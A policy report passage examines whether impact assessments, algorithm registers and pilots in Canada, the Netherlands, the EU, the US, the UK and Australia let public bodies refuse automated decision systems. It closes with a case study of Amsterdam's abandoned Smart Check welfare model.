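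Many legal systems also require officials to hear a person before deciding against them, and that duty remains. The person may know something that is not in the file, as the woman with the A$4,680 Robodebt demand knew when her job had started. A more accurate model would flag fewer people without cause, and software could help people prepare their answers. But an official would still have to listen to each person flagged and be able to change the decision. In the worked example, if a hearing takes two hours, the 1,000 people the model flags would need 2,000 hours of hearings a year, compared with 1,400 hours for the 700 people staff flag.

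## Can an impact assessment end in a no?

Most official impact assessments cannot end a project by themselves. Officials answer questions about a proposed system, the answers produce a score or a report, and a worse result leads to more safeguards. A few rules require an agency to stop, but often only because it skipped the assessment or did it badly, so a system may still go ahead after a complete assessment with a very bad result.

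### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes administrative decisions about people or helps officials make them. They do so at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide, describes an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Another 41 questions cover mitigation, meaning measures that reduce the risk, and are worth up to 77 points. The score leads to a level in three steps:

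1. The department adds up its risk points.
2. If it has at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the risk total.
3. It divides the result by 169. Up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

Suppose a department plans a system to select benefit claims for investigation, and its answers add up to 96 risk points. That is 57% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. Its mitigation measures earn 61 points, but a deduction from the risk score requires 61.6. With one more mitigation point, the risk score would fall to 81.6, or 48%, which is Level II. At Level III, an official must make the final decision in each case and the head of the department must approve the system. Neither rule applies at Level II. In one published assessment, a department earned one mitigation point for preparing a concept case for a government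 technology board. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but a point for paperwork like this could remove the requirement that an official make the final decision.

The weights also affect the result. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about the impact on people. A system that scored the maximum for its project, type of decision and impact, but zero for its software and data, would get 82 points, or 49%, which is still Level II. No real benefits system would score zero on data, because it needs personal information. But a simple formula that anyone can explain, like the one behind Robodebt, would probably get few points for its algorithm however much harm it did.

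The secretariat also tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know an answer. Departments know least at the start of design, so the first assessment tends to understate the risk, at the point when dropping the project would cost the least.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out what each level requires. In its 2023 version, a Level IV system needs:

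- a review by at least two outside experts, published in full or in summary before launch;
- an analysis of how the system affects different groups of people;
- a notice to the public through every service channel, and published documentation of how the system works;
- a human who makes the final decision;
- an explanation for everyone to whom the department refuses a benefit or service;
- recurring training for staff, and a check that they have completed it;
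- a plan for periods when the system is unavailable;
- approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

The last requirement gives people outside the department the authority to refuse, and they would have better information than the Australian ministers who approved Robodebt, since the assessment and the expert reviews exist by then. But the directive does not set a result at which the Treasury Board must say no, and a system needs about 128 of the 169 points to reach the Board. At Levels I and II, the 2023 version did not require anyone's approval. A draft revision, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), made the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme the approver at those levels, and that may well be the person who wants the system. The draft also left out the plan for periods when the system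 is unavailable, the nearest thing in the directive to a fallback.

Expert review starts at Level II. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the department chooses the reviewers and should allow perhaps one to three months. The review takes place just before launch so that the experts can examine the actual system. Their report lists major issues, minor issues and recommendations, which the guide describes as specific actions and areas for improvement. A reviewer could write in the conclusion that the project should end, but the guide does not list this as a possible finding. The department may also reject recommendations if it gives its reasons. Publishing a harsh review gives it some force, but by then the department has already built or bought the system.

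### What one department answered

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is a completed questionnaire about a machine learning model. The department pays Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, and must recalculate claims when new information arrives. It has had about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce its backlog, it trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department would then close the claims predicted to stay unchanged, with staff checking some at random.

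The answers came to 30 risk points, 18% of today's maximum, and the system was placed at Level I. It therefore needed no expert review, notice to claimants or approval.

One question was whether the department had considered non-automated processes, and it answered yes. The next question was why it had identified automation as the preferred option, which assumes that it had. The department replied that the model would reduce the backlog and free officers for more important cases. It did not name any alternative, such as temporary staff, or explain why automation was better. It pasted the same reply into its answers to five other questions, including why the effect on people's rights would be small.

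The department also had to state what would happen if it did not deploy the system. It answered that it could not deliver the service in a timely or efficient manner, which added two points to the risk score. This makes some sense, because dependence on software is a risk. But the answer changes only the total, and nobody has to decide whether the department could manage without the system.

The project may well have been sensible, since the old claims were waiting anyway and officers would still recalculate a claim if the person asked about it. The department reported that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. If this means that nine in ten of the claims it labels unchanged really are, then 1,000 of every 10,000 closed claims should have led to a different benefit, in some cases a higher one. Closing claims this way might still be better than leaving everyone in the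 queue, but the assessment does not compare the two. It also gives the project's phase as "implementation", so this version came after the decision to automate. One assessment cannot show how departments usually answer, but this one shows that a department can complete the questionnaire without seriously comparing the options.

### Assessments built around human rights

The Dutch government commissioned the IAMA, an impact assessment for human rights and algorithms that has no overall score. Researchers at Utrecht University developed it in 2021. The second version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), describes it as an instrument for discussion and decision-making among people from different disciplines. It also covers algorithms that do not use AI, so a public body could use it for a calculator as simple as Robodebt's.

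The 2021 version began with why the body wanted an algorithm, then covered what would go into it and how staff would use it. In the last part, the team identified the human rights at stake and judged how serious the interference was, whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the aim justified the harm. This resembles the proportionality test that courts apply, and a project can fail it. If a reminder letter would prevent as many errors as profiling every family, the profiling is unnecessary and the body should not build the model.

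The IAMA's weakness is that the team carrying out a project can also judge whether it passes, because there is no outside approver. The Dutch government recommends the IAMA but does not generally require it, although it has been exploring a firmer duty for certain types of algorithm. *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), an official notice from Digital Government, explains that the new version also fits the EU's AI Act.

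Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk AI system, such as one that helps decide who receives a benefit. The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) explains that the public body must describe how, why and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they might suffer. It must also describe the human oversight and the measures against the risks. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible for AI products. The body does not have to describe alternatives to the system or get the regulator's approval. It could therefore find serious risks, describe its precautions, notify the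 regulator and start using the system.

Gill-Pedro nevertheless sees the assessment as an important opportunity to refuse, because the Act does not require anyone to use AI. Member states generally cannot demand more than the Act does from companies that develop high-risk systems. But he argues that public bodies may assess a system more thoroughly than the Act requires, and may reject it even if it meets every legal standard.

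The Act's preamble poses a difficulty for this argument because it rules out national restrictions on the use of AI unless the Act allows them. Gill-Pedro answers by citing *Keck*, a 1993 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice exempted certain rules about how goods are sold from the ban on trade barriers, provided they applied to all traders alike. He considers a public body's refusal to deploy a system comparable, and concludes that a supplier could not challenge it under EU free-movement law. No court has tested this. The argument looks strongest when an agency turns down a particular product, and weaker when a government forbids all its agencies to use a whole class of certified systems.

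If he is right, a public body can refuse a system more easily than a regulator can remove it. The public body only has to decide not to use the system, while a regulator that orders a certified product off the market may have to rebut a presumption that the product meets the rules, and the supplier can go to court. This makes the assessment before use more valuable, but Article 27 still leaves the decision to a body that may already want the system.

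### Rules that can force a stop

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees US federal agencies, told them to weigh the benefits of AI that affects people's rights or safety against its risks. Agencies were not to use the AI if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks.

The office replaced this guidance in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, which shifted the emphasis to minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and complete an impact assessment before using it. They must also monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements.

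An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system. The officer has to determine in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report waivers to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary. The written reasons are a useful safeguard, but the White House also expects these officers to promote AI in their agencies. The reasons would be more credible if someone who isn't responsible for promoting AI also had to agree to the waiver.

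Srinivasan and Laird report that Virginia requires an agency to establish that AI is the best of several options before using it. If nobody has compared the options, the agency cannot show this and has not met the condition. In Canada, by contrast, a department that doesn't know an answer takes the lowest risk score and carries on. But Virginia's rule depends on who checks the proof, because an agency that judges its own case could satisfy it with a paragraph like the Canadian one.

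In the UK, the strongest power to stop a project comes from data protection law. Before a public body uses personal data in a way that is likely to be high-risk, it must complete a data protection impact assessment, which covers whether the use is necessary and proportionate. If a high risk remains despite the precautions, the body must consult the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, before it starts, and the regulator can forbid the use. EU data protection law has a similar procedure. But the body has to consult the regulator only if it admits that the risk is still high, and a team that wants to proceed has a reason to describe its precautions as sufficient.

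Parliament has also relaxed the law on fully automated decisions, which used to be prohibited if they had significant effects, apart from certain exceptions. *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026), on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, reports that the regulator considers the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to have replaced this prohibition with "a right of challenge with safeguards". Officials who might once have found a fully automated decision unlawful may now find only that they must add safeguards.

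Since Robodebt, Australia has developed an AI impact assessment tool for federal agencies. Its Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) tested a draft with 21 volunteer agencies between September and November 2024. The draft included a question about non-AI alternatives. The DTA also advises agencies to ensure that someone can answer a court's questions about an action taken by an AI system. If Human Services had needed such a person before launching Robodebt, it would have had to find an official willing to defend income averaging before a judge. This is a good test of a proposal, though an agency might still name someone in the hope that no case reaches court.

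The European Law Institute, an association of European lawyers, drafted its *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) as a proposal that legislatures could adopt. A public authority would have to report on a planned system's effectiveness, risks and legality, and on whether there are reasonable alternatives. For high-risk systems, a board of independent experts with access to the source code and data would audit the report. The supervisory authority, not the project's managers, would appoint the board. The public could then comment, and the authority would have to publish a reasoned final opinion.

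A negative opinion is possible, but the rules never require one. The drafters state that the assessment "is not a licensing procedure" and leave the decision to the public authority's discretion. The supervisory authority can stop a system, or ask a court to, if the public authority has not assessed it properly and ignores a recommendation. If the assessment is sound, the supervisory authority cannot do this, however bad the findings. US environmental law on roads and dams has the same limitation.

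Having to publish the report might still have made Robodebt harder to launch. Australian officials kept the 2014 legal advice to themselves. Under the model rules, they would have had to publish a statement explaining why income averaging was lawful. They could have written a weak one, as Social Services did in 2017, but lawyers and welfare groups could have attacked it before the first letter went out.

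One of the drafters' suggestions would make refusal less likely. In their example screening questionnaire, an authority could deduct ten points from a system's risk score if another authority had already assessed the same system. This saves work, but a model that performs well in one city may do badly in another with different records, and a mistake in the first assessment would make it easier for the system to spread.

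The table compares the tools by what happens after a bad result.

| Tool | When it is due | What the worst result triggers | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Start of design, and before launch | The most safeguards, plus ministers' approval | Treasury Board at Level IV, department head at Level III |
| Dutch IAMA | Best before design, usually voluntary | Nothing automatic | The body itself |
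| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Before first use | Precautions and notice to the regulator | The body itself |
| US memorandum of 2025 | Before use | A duty to stop if the system fails the minimum practices | The agency, unless it grants a waiver |
| UK data protection assessment | Before high-risk use of personal data | Consultation with the regulator if the risk stays high | The body or the regulator |
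| European Law Institute's proposal | Before use | Expert audit and public consultation | The body, or the supervisor if the assessment is missing or inadequate |

### What the published assessments can show

*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a report for the World Privacy Forum, lists Canada's employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the federal police among the agencies that have evaluated systems with the Canadian questionnaire. The Open Government Partnership, an international body of governments and civil society groups, reports that the Treasury Board has been making the tool more flexible for low-impact systems to encourage compliance. This suggests that some departments have not complied, but it doesn't show how many.

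Counting the published assessments would not show how often they end in refusal. The secretariat wants departments to publish the final version before a system goes into production. A department that completes its first assessment in the design phase and then drops the project has no final version to publish. Almost all published Canadian assessments therefore cover systems that a department decided to launch.

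The collections of cancelled systems do not fill this gap. The Data Justice Lab did not list impact assessments among the factors it recorded, although some assessments may have contributed to a government's doubts. Its search also ended five months after Canada's departments had to comply with the directive, which is too early to learn much about it.

Of the cases described so far, Rotterdam's comes closest to a refusal based on an assessment, but by then the city had been selecting people with its welfare model for about four years. An assessment can provide reasons to stop, as it did there, and still come too late to protect the people already selected.

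The Dutch evidence on the IAMA mostly concerns the quality of discussion. PrivacyWeb's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten* summarises pilots at 15 government organisations. Participants were often sceptical beforehand but generally left with a good impression, and they valued hearing legal, ethical and technical views together. They also found the process time-consuming at times and some questions less relevant. Their satisfaction is a reason to keep holding such meetings, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a decision.

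Canadian officials have recognised some of the weaknesses themselves. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the reasons for automation, expert review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges.

### Designs that leave room for refusal

An assessment has the best chance of changing the decision if the body completes it before inviting tenders. Much of the work can be done before a system is chosen, despite the common objection that nobody can assess a system at that stage. In the Canadian questionnaire, only the 18 questions about the system and its algorithm clearly depend on the product, and they account for at most 32 of the 169 points. A department can answer most of the others before the tender, such as what the decision is, whom it affects, how hard an error would be to reverse and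 which records are available, and add the rest after testing. The guidebooks from Srinivasan and Laird and from Kawakami and colleagues also put the question of whether to automate this early.

Having outsiders do the judging probably matters more than the wording of the form. The best evidence comes from the Norwegian construction appraisals, although they did not involve software. Outside reviewers recommended doing nothing or the minimum far more often than the project teams did. The Canadian reviewers are also outsiders, but the department selects them. A body of experts like the one in the European Law Institute's rules would be more independent but would know less about the department's work.

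The form should also require an answer of "proceed", "proceed with these changes" or "do not proceed", and a signature from someone who does not run the project. A Canadian reviewer currently has to go beyond the guide's headings to recommend ending a project. If the form offered all three answers, a reviewer who chose "proceed" would be making a judgment they might later have to defend.

Automatically refusing every system above a certain score is less attractive. Teams already have a reason to look for the one extra mitigation point that would lower their impact level, and they would try harder if the alternative were cancellation. Fixed prohibitions work better for conditions that are hard to dispute, such as having no legal basis for using the data or no comparison with the existing process. An official can check whether the comparison exists without calculating how harmful the system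 is.

The main objection to all of this is that it adds delay and paperwork, which can also harm people. In the earlier example, the model would have saved the benefits office about 1,070 staff hours a year. A three-month review would therefore forgo about 270 hours of savings, and if the review itself took 200 hours, the total would be 470. Suppose that withdrawing a faulty system and correcting its decisions took 10,000 hours. Reviews would then save staff time overall if they stopped at least one faulty system in every 21 systems examined. The 200 and 10,000 hours are invented figures. The calculation also leaves out the harm to applicants who wait longer during the review, which strengthens the case for speed where the queue is long, and the harm a faulty system would do to people, which is a reason for more care.

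The objection is right for harmless tools. An office that wants software to sort incoming post by department should not need two professors and a committee of ministers. A short screening can exempt such tools, as long as the team cannot exempt itself by leaving the difficult questions unanswered.

It is harder to keep a no possible in an emergency. The European Law Institute would let an authority use a system first and assess it immediately afterwards if the emergency is imminent, delay would significantly harm the system's purpose, and using the system unassessed is no riskier than waiting. California's employment department could have made much the same case for the fraud detection system it bought during the pandemic. Switching the system off if the assessment isn't finished by a deadline would limit the damage, but only if the department still had staff who could take over the work.

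## What do algorithm registers show about decisions not to automate?

Algorithm registers show very little about decisions not to automate, because they list systems, and a body that rejects a proposal has no system to list. The Dutch register comes closest, since it keeps entries for systems that public bodies have stopped using, but those entries often don't explain why the body stopped.

### What a Dutch entry contains

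The Dutch government launched its national register in early 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. Each public body writes its own entries. An entry gives the algorithm's name, a contact address, its start and end dates, and its status ("in development", "in use" or "out of use"). Longer fields cover the purpose, the data, the role of staff, the risks and any impact assessments. The body is supposed to weigh the algorithm's advantages against its disadvantages in a field called "considerations". There is no field for the alternatives the body considered.

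Entries fall into three categories. The first is high-risk AI systems as the EU's AI Act defines them, and the second is "impactful" algorithms, which affect people or organisations. Central government departments have promised to list both. Listing algorithms in the third category, "other", is voluntary.

The Algorithm Register had 675 entries on 1 January 2025 and 1,000 by that September, according to the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). It listed 1,424 in April 2026, when Digital Government reported that more than 500 government bodies had contributed.

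### How complete it is

These totals do not show how many algorithms are missing from the register. Open State (2024), a Dutch group that campaigns for transparency, estimated that after two years the register contained only 2% of the government algorithms with a serious impact. The figure is rough, since nobody had counted the unregistered ones, but the register has not grown nearly enough to close a gap that large.

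Parliament asked in January 2025 whether publication should become a legal duty. The state secretary, E. van Marum, replied in September that it was not yet the right time. The register was growing, departments had promised to list their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year, and the AI Act had made it clearer which systems need extra transparency. The ministry also planned to turn the Algorithm Framework, the government's guidance on using algorithms responsibly, into standards that an independent auditor could check. Each body would answer for the result to its own elected council or board. These are fair reasons to expect more entries, but they don't give a body with an embarrassing system any reason to list it.

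At the ministry's request, the central government's internal auditor examined 37 register entries from ten national bodies. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article for municipal staff, summarises the results, which were published in October 2026. Officials had almost always filled in the administrative fields properly, but two thirds of the entries had nothing under impact assessments, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries. Under "considerations", officials had written almost only about advantages.

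Five of the ten bodies had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought. Checking existing entries cannot show how many algorithms are missing from the register, but this finding suggests that many of the missing ones were bought. A body that does not record the software it buys is also unlikely to record the software it decided not to buy. In a companion study of the Algorithm Framework, the auditor found only two algorithms with measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Without such indicators, a body would struggle to explain why it had stopped a system.

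The benefits office at the centre of the childcare scandal is among those behind with their register entries. By June 2025 it had published five, although its own inventory contained 26 impactful algorithms or groups of them. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news report based on the newspaper de Volkskrant, describes one that was still missing on 5 December 2026. Since 2022 the office has used it to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them personal help. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, but the national audit office warned in 2025 that colleagues who look for abuse could read the helpers' notes. Parents who do not know that the system exists cannot ask the office to reconsider it.

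### Smart Check after the stop

Amsterdam registered Smart Check, a model it tested for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness* (a machine-translated title), has the status "Out of use" and the end date September 2023. Most of the text dates from before the city stopped using the model. The city describes the pilot, which ran from April to July 2023, in the present tense and says that it will decide afterwards whether the new method is better for residents.

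The city lists three advantages under "considerations" and repeats them under the technical design: the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics, was better than an employee at judging which applications to investigate, and led to fewer unnecessary investigations. The city found bias in the model during the pilot, but the entry contains neither the results nor a reason for stopping. A welfare office in another city could therefore read the entry as a case for building such a model.

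The entry probably reflects what Amsterdam believed before the pilot, and keeping an outdated entry is better than deleting it. It also links to the data protection assessment, which many entries do not. But the entry was last changed in September 2025, two years after the city stopped the project, so the city has had time to add a sentence about what it found.

Rotterdam did better with the same register, since its entry explains why it gave up an improved version of its welfare model. The register therefore has room for a reason, but whether one appears depends on whoever writes the entry. Readers cannot infer the reason from the label "out of use", because it applies both to a system that discriminated and to one that a newer version has replaced.

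### Algorithms that drop off the list

Decisions made before a system goes live are harder to see. The finance ministry told parliament in June 2025 that the tax authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms, dealt with 39 of them and, after grouping similar ones, published 35 entries (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025). The ministry added that the final number could change, partly because some algorithms would not go into use after all.

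That remark is one of the few official signs that such decisions happen. If ten of the 45 remaining algorithms never go live, the tax authority will publish fewer entries than it planned, and the register will contain nothing about the ten. An outsider who notices the lower number cannot tell whether the missing algorithms failed a test, were unlawful, ran out of funding or were grouped with others.

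The social affairs ministry gave a similar explanation in a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer. The Inlichtingenbureau, the data exchange that Dutch municipalities use, had 16 impactful algorithms instead of the 25 announced a year earlier, partly because one of its services had ended. Again, the smaller total is the only trace of the service that ended.

### The UK, Canada and the United States

Other governments' lists differ most in what they cover. UK government departments must publish a transparency record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. For local councils this is voluntary. Canada's federal AI register, which opened in November 2025, is wider in one respect, because it includes tools that only staff use. US federal agencies have published yearly inventories since an executive order of December 2020. These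 cover almost any use of AI, but leave out national security systems and state governments' use of AI.

A retired system can remain visible in all three countries because each list has a label for it. Retired systems are easiest to miss in the US, where agencies publish a new inventory each time and a reader may have to compare several years of inventories to find out which systems are gone.

None of the three governments asks its agencies to list proposals they rejected. The Canadian and US lists do include projects still in development, so if an agency drops one and marks it as retired, the list records that decision, though not necessarily the reason. In the UK template, departments answer questions about what process the tool replaced and which alternatives they considered. They answer only for tools they chose, but the same questions would work just as well for tools they turned down.

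### What an entry for a refusal would contain

Such an entry could be short, because there is no running system to describe. The benefits office from the earlier worked example, which compared a vendor's fraud model with its own staff, could write:

- *Problem:* about 500 of our 10,000 applications a year contain errors, and staff find 280 of them.
- *Options considered:* a vendor's model, 300 more checks by staff, and a simpler form.
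- *Decision and reason:* we did not buy the model. In our test it wrongly flagged 3.3 more people for each additional error it found, and our limit was three. We are introducing the simpler form.
- *Conditions for reopening:* a model finds more than 280 errors in 700 checks on our own cases, or staff still miss more than 200 errors after a year with the new form.

The entry also needs the job title of the official who made the decision, and a date so that later readers know how old the tested model was.

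The office itself would probably use the entry most if the proposal came back. Registering already helps bodies understand their own systems. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), staff at the Dutch competition regulator say the register gave them a clearer picture of which algorithms they use and why.

Other public bodies could also learn from a stated reason for not automating. If a council considering a system like Hackney's for identifying families in need knew that uneven data had ended that project, it could check its own records first. It should not simply copy the refusal, because its own data and staff may be different. To check whether the same problem applies, it would find "a third of our school absence records are missing" much more useful than "the model is inaccurate".

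If registers recorded decisions not to automate, researchers would have a sample of early refusals, which they now lack, to compare with the scandals that reach the press. The sample would be biased, since bodies would be quicker to publish the refusals they are proud of. Council members and auditors could also see whether a body ever rejects a proposal. If one has approved forty proposals in a row, somebody should probably look at how it compares them.

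A public body can't publish every idea raised in a meeting. A workable rule would be to publish only abandoned proposals that had reached a written business case, a tender or a pilot, and that would have counted as high-risk or impactful if they had gone ahead. Some bodies might drop doubtful proposals earlier to avoid the paperwork, which would do no harm.

Existing proposals for stronger registers do not go this far. In *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector*, AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, calls for a legal duty to register every system that public administrations use, along with its purpose, its developers and the results of its impact assessment. That would close much of the gap that Open State measured, but it would not cover rejected systems, because they are not in use. An official who spoke to Digital Government about the Dutch register called registration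 "just the starting point" for a discussion that includes whether to discontinue some applications. A list of past refusals, with reasons, would inform that discussion.

### Objections to publishing refusals

The first objection is the work involved. The justice ministry, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025), told parliament that careful documentation takes considerable effort for the more than 40 organisations that fall under it or the asylum ministry. The data protection regulator, the AP, notes that smaller organisations lag behind more often because they have little spare capacity. A body with unregistered systems in use should register those first, since they affect people now.

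Most of the work of registering a refusal to automate is in making the decision properly. If the body has already written down its reasons, publishing them takes an hour or two. Even at four hours an entry, the time is recovered if one entry in fifty spares another body a 200-hour test (both figures are invented). Officials can also reuse documents. In notes for a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the health ministry suggested pointing to algorithms that were already public elsewhere instead of registering them twice. Voluntary registration would not be new either, since 18 of the 32 entries that the justice and asylum organisations had published by July 2025 were not required.

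Embarrassment is a harder problem. An entry might reveal that a body spent a year on a project with no legal basis, or that a minister's favourite idea failed its test. Officials may therefore give a bland reason, such as a change of priorities, and some may continue a weak project to avoid writing the entry. The auditor's finding about "considerations" shows how officials already write about their own systems when the public can read it. Naming the responsible office instead of individuals would reduce the pressure, as would delaying publication by about six months. It might also help that an early refusal looks more sensible than a late one. Some published reasons would still not be frank, so auditors would need access to the original decision.

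Publishing a refusal is less likely to help fraudsters than publishing details of a system in use, because there is no model to evade. But a good entry also describes the existing process, and publishing that staff miss 220 of 500 errors, and which ones, would help dishonest applicants. In Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), Dutch ministers promised that national bodies would register their risk-selection algorithms by the end of 2026, but accepted that they may withhold selection criteria that fraudsters could misuse. The justice organisations keep an internal record where publication would harm investigations. In such cases, AlgorithmWatch wants the full information to go to an oversight institution, with a public note saying so. An office that rejects a model could do something similar, publishing the rejection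 and its reasons while keeping the details of the missed errors for its auditors.

Vendors may object that a published refusal reveals trade secrets or damages their reputation. The concern about secrets is reasonable, since a vendor may have shown the office its source code or prices in confidence, but the office can report how many people the model wrongly flagged without explaining how the model works. Reputation is harder to deal with, because a test on one office's untidy records may make a decent product look bad. If the office leaves out the vendor's name, the next buyer cannot tell whether it is looking at the same product. It would be fairer to name the product and version, describe the test and let the vendor add a short reply. The office should say in the tender documents that it will do this, before any vendor has a bad result.

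## How should a pilot be run so that it can end in a no?

A pilot is often a public body's last chance to refuse a system at low cost. But the people who run it usually want the system to succeed, and unless the criteria for rejecting it are set beforehand, they can decide what counts as success after seeing the results. Amsterdam piloted a welfare model called Smart Check in 2023 and gave it up. The UK tax authority piloted a way of finding parents who had moved abroad, was pleased with the results, and then stopped child benefit for thousands of families who were entitled to it.

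### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing software to take over this selection from caseworkers. It hoped to investigate fewer people, choose them more accurately, avoid bias and outperform its staff. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection.

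The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. Its developers left out sex, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin. They chose a type of model that let officials see what had raised a score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the suspicion had been justified in more than half of those, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore learned from a group in which errors were far more common than among ordinary applicants.

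The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council got some variables removed, including age. In March 2022 it still asked the city to end the experiment, because it considered an algorithm disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued.

### A test without consequences

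Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists re-examined the applications it selected and judged whether each deserved investigation. Their findings had no effect on the applicants, so a bad model could not harm them at this stage.

The model was biased. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few public bodies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

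These results depend on how the city defined bias. Lighthouse Reports gives the following figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city used the measure in the middle row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure the model disadvantaged people without Dutch citizenship, but on the measure in the last row it disadvantaged Dutch citizens, because flags against them were more often wrong. As with courts' reoffending scores, a model generally cannot equalise all three measures at once when error rates really differ between groups. A limit on bias is therefore of little use unless it is tied to a specific measure.

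To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose that 60 of 100 past cases from non-Western applicants contained errors, against 40 of 100 from Western applicants. Counting each non-Western case with an error as 0.83 of a case, and each one without as 1.25, brings the group's weighted error rate to 50%. Swapping the two weights does the same for the Western cases. The model is then less likely to treat anything associated with nationality as a sign of error.

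On the old applications, this almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests showed the model to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than others, and that gap grew.

### The live pilot

Published accounts give different dates for the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that officials had planned to start in March 2023. The Algorithm Register gives April to July, in a text the city wrote before the pilot ended. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the results, gives June to August. These dates are the most likely, because the others look like plans and the register lists September 2023 as the system's end date.

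In the pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time real investigations followed. The number of investigations rose, although the main aim had been to reduce it, and the model was hardly better than staff at finding applications that deserved one. Bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others.

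The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants because the training cases contained so many errors, which could explain the rise in investigations. The city could have raised the threshold. The new bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it because the numbers are small. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men (an invented share), it would have wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. A gap that size arises by chance about 15% of the time.

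The model wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often than other applicants, as caseworkers had. The pilot could not show whether the model treated these groups worse than staff would have, because, according to Lighthouse Reports, it had fully replaced the staff's selection and left nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center's account has a human reviewing each application alongside the model. The register probably explains the difference, because it describes staff checking applications *after* the model had flagged them. Such a check can correct a flag, but it does not show whom a caseworker would have chosen without the model. The city could still compare the pilot's totals with earlier figures for its staff, but those came from other applicants.

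### Why the city could stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, and others on the team wanted about twelve more months to refine the model. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

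Several things made his decision easier. The aims were specific enough that the model's failure to meet them was clear, and the team had understood from the first test that the city would cancel the project if it could not correct the bias. The city had built Smart Check itself, for an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, so it had no supplier to compensate. Caseworkers could take over the selection again. If the register's end date is right, the model had also been out of use for about two months, so he only had to refuse to restart it.

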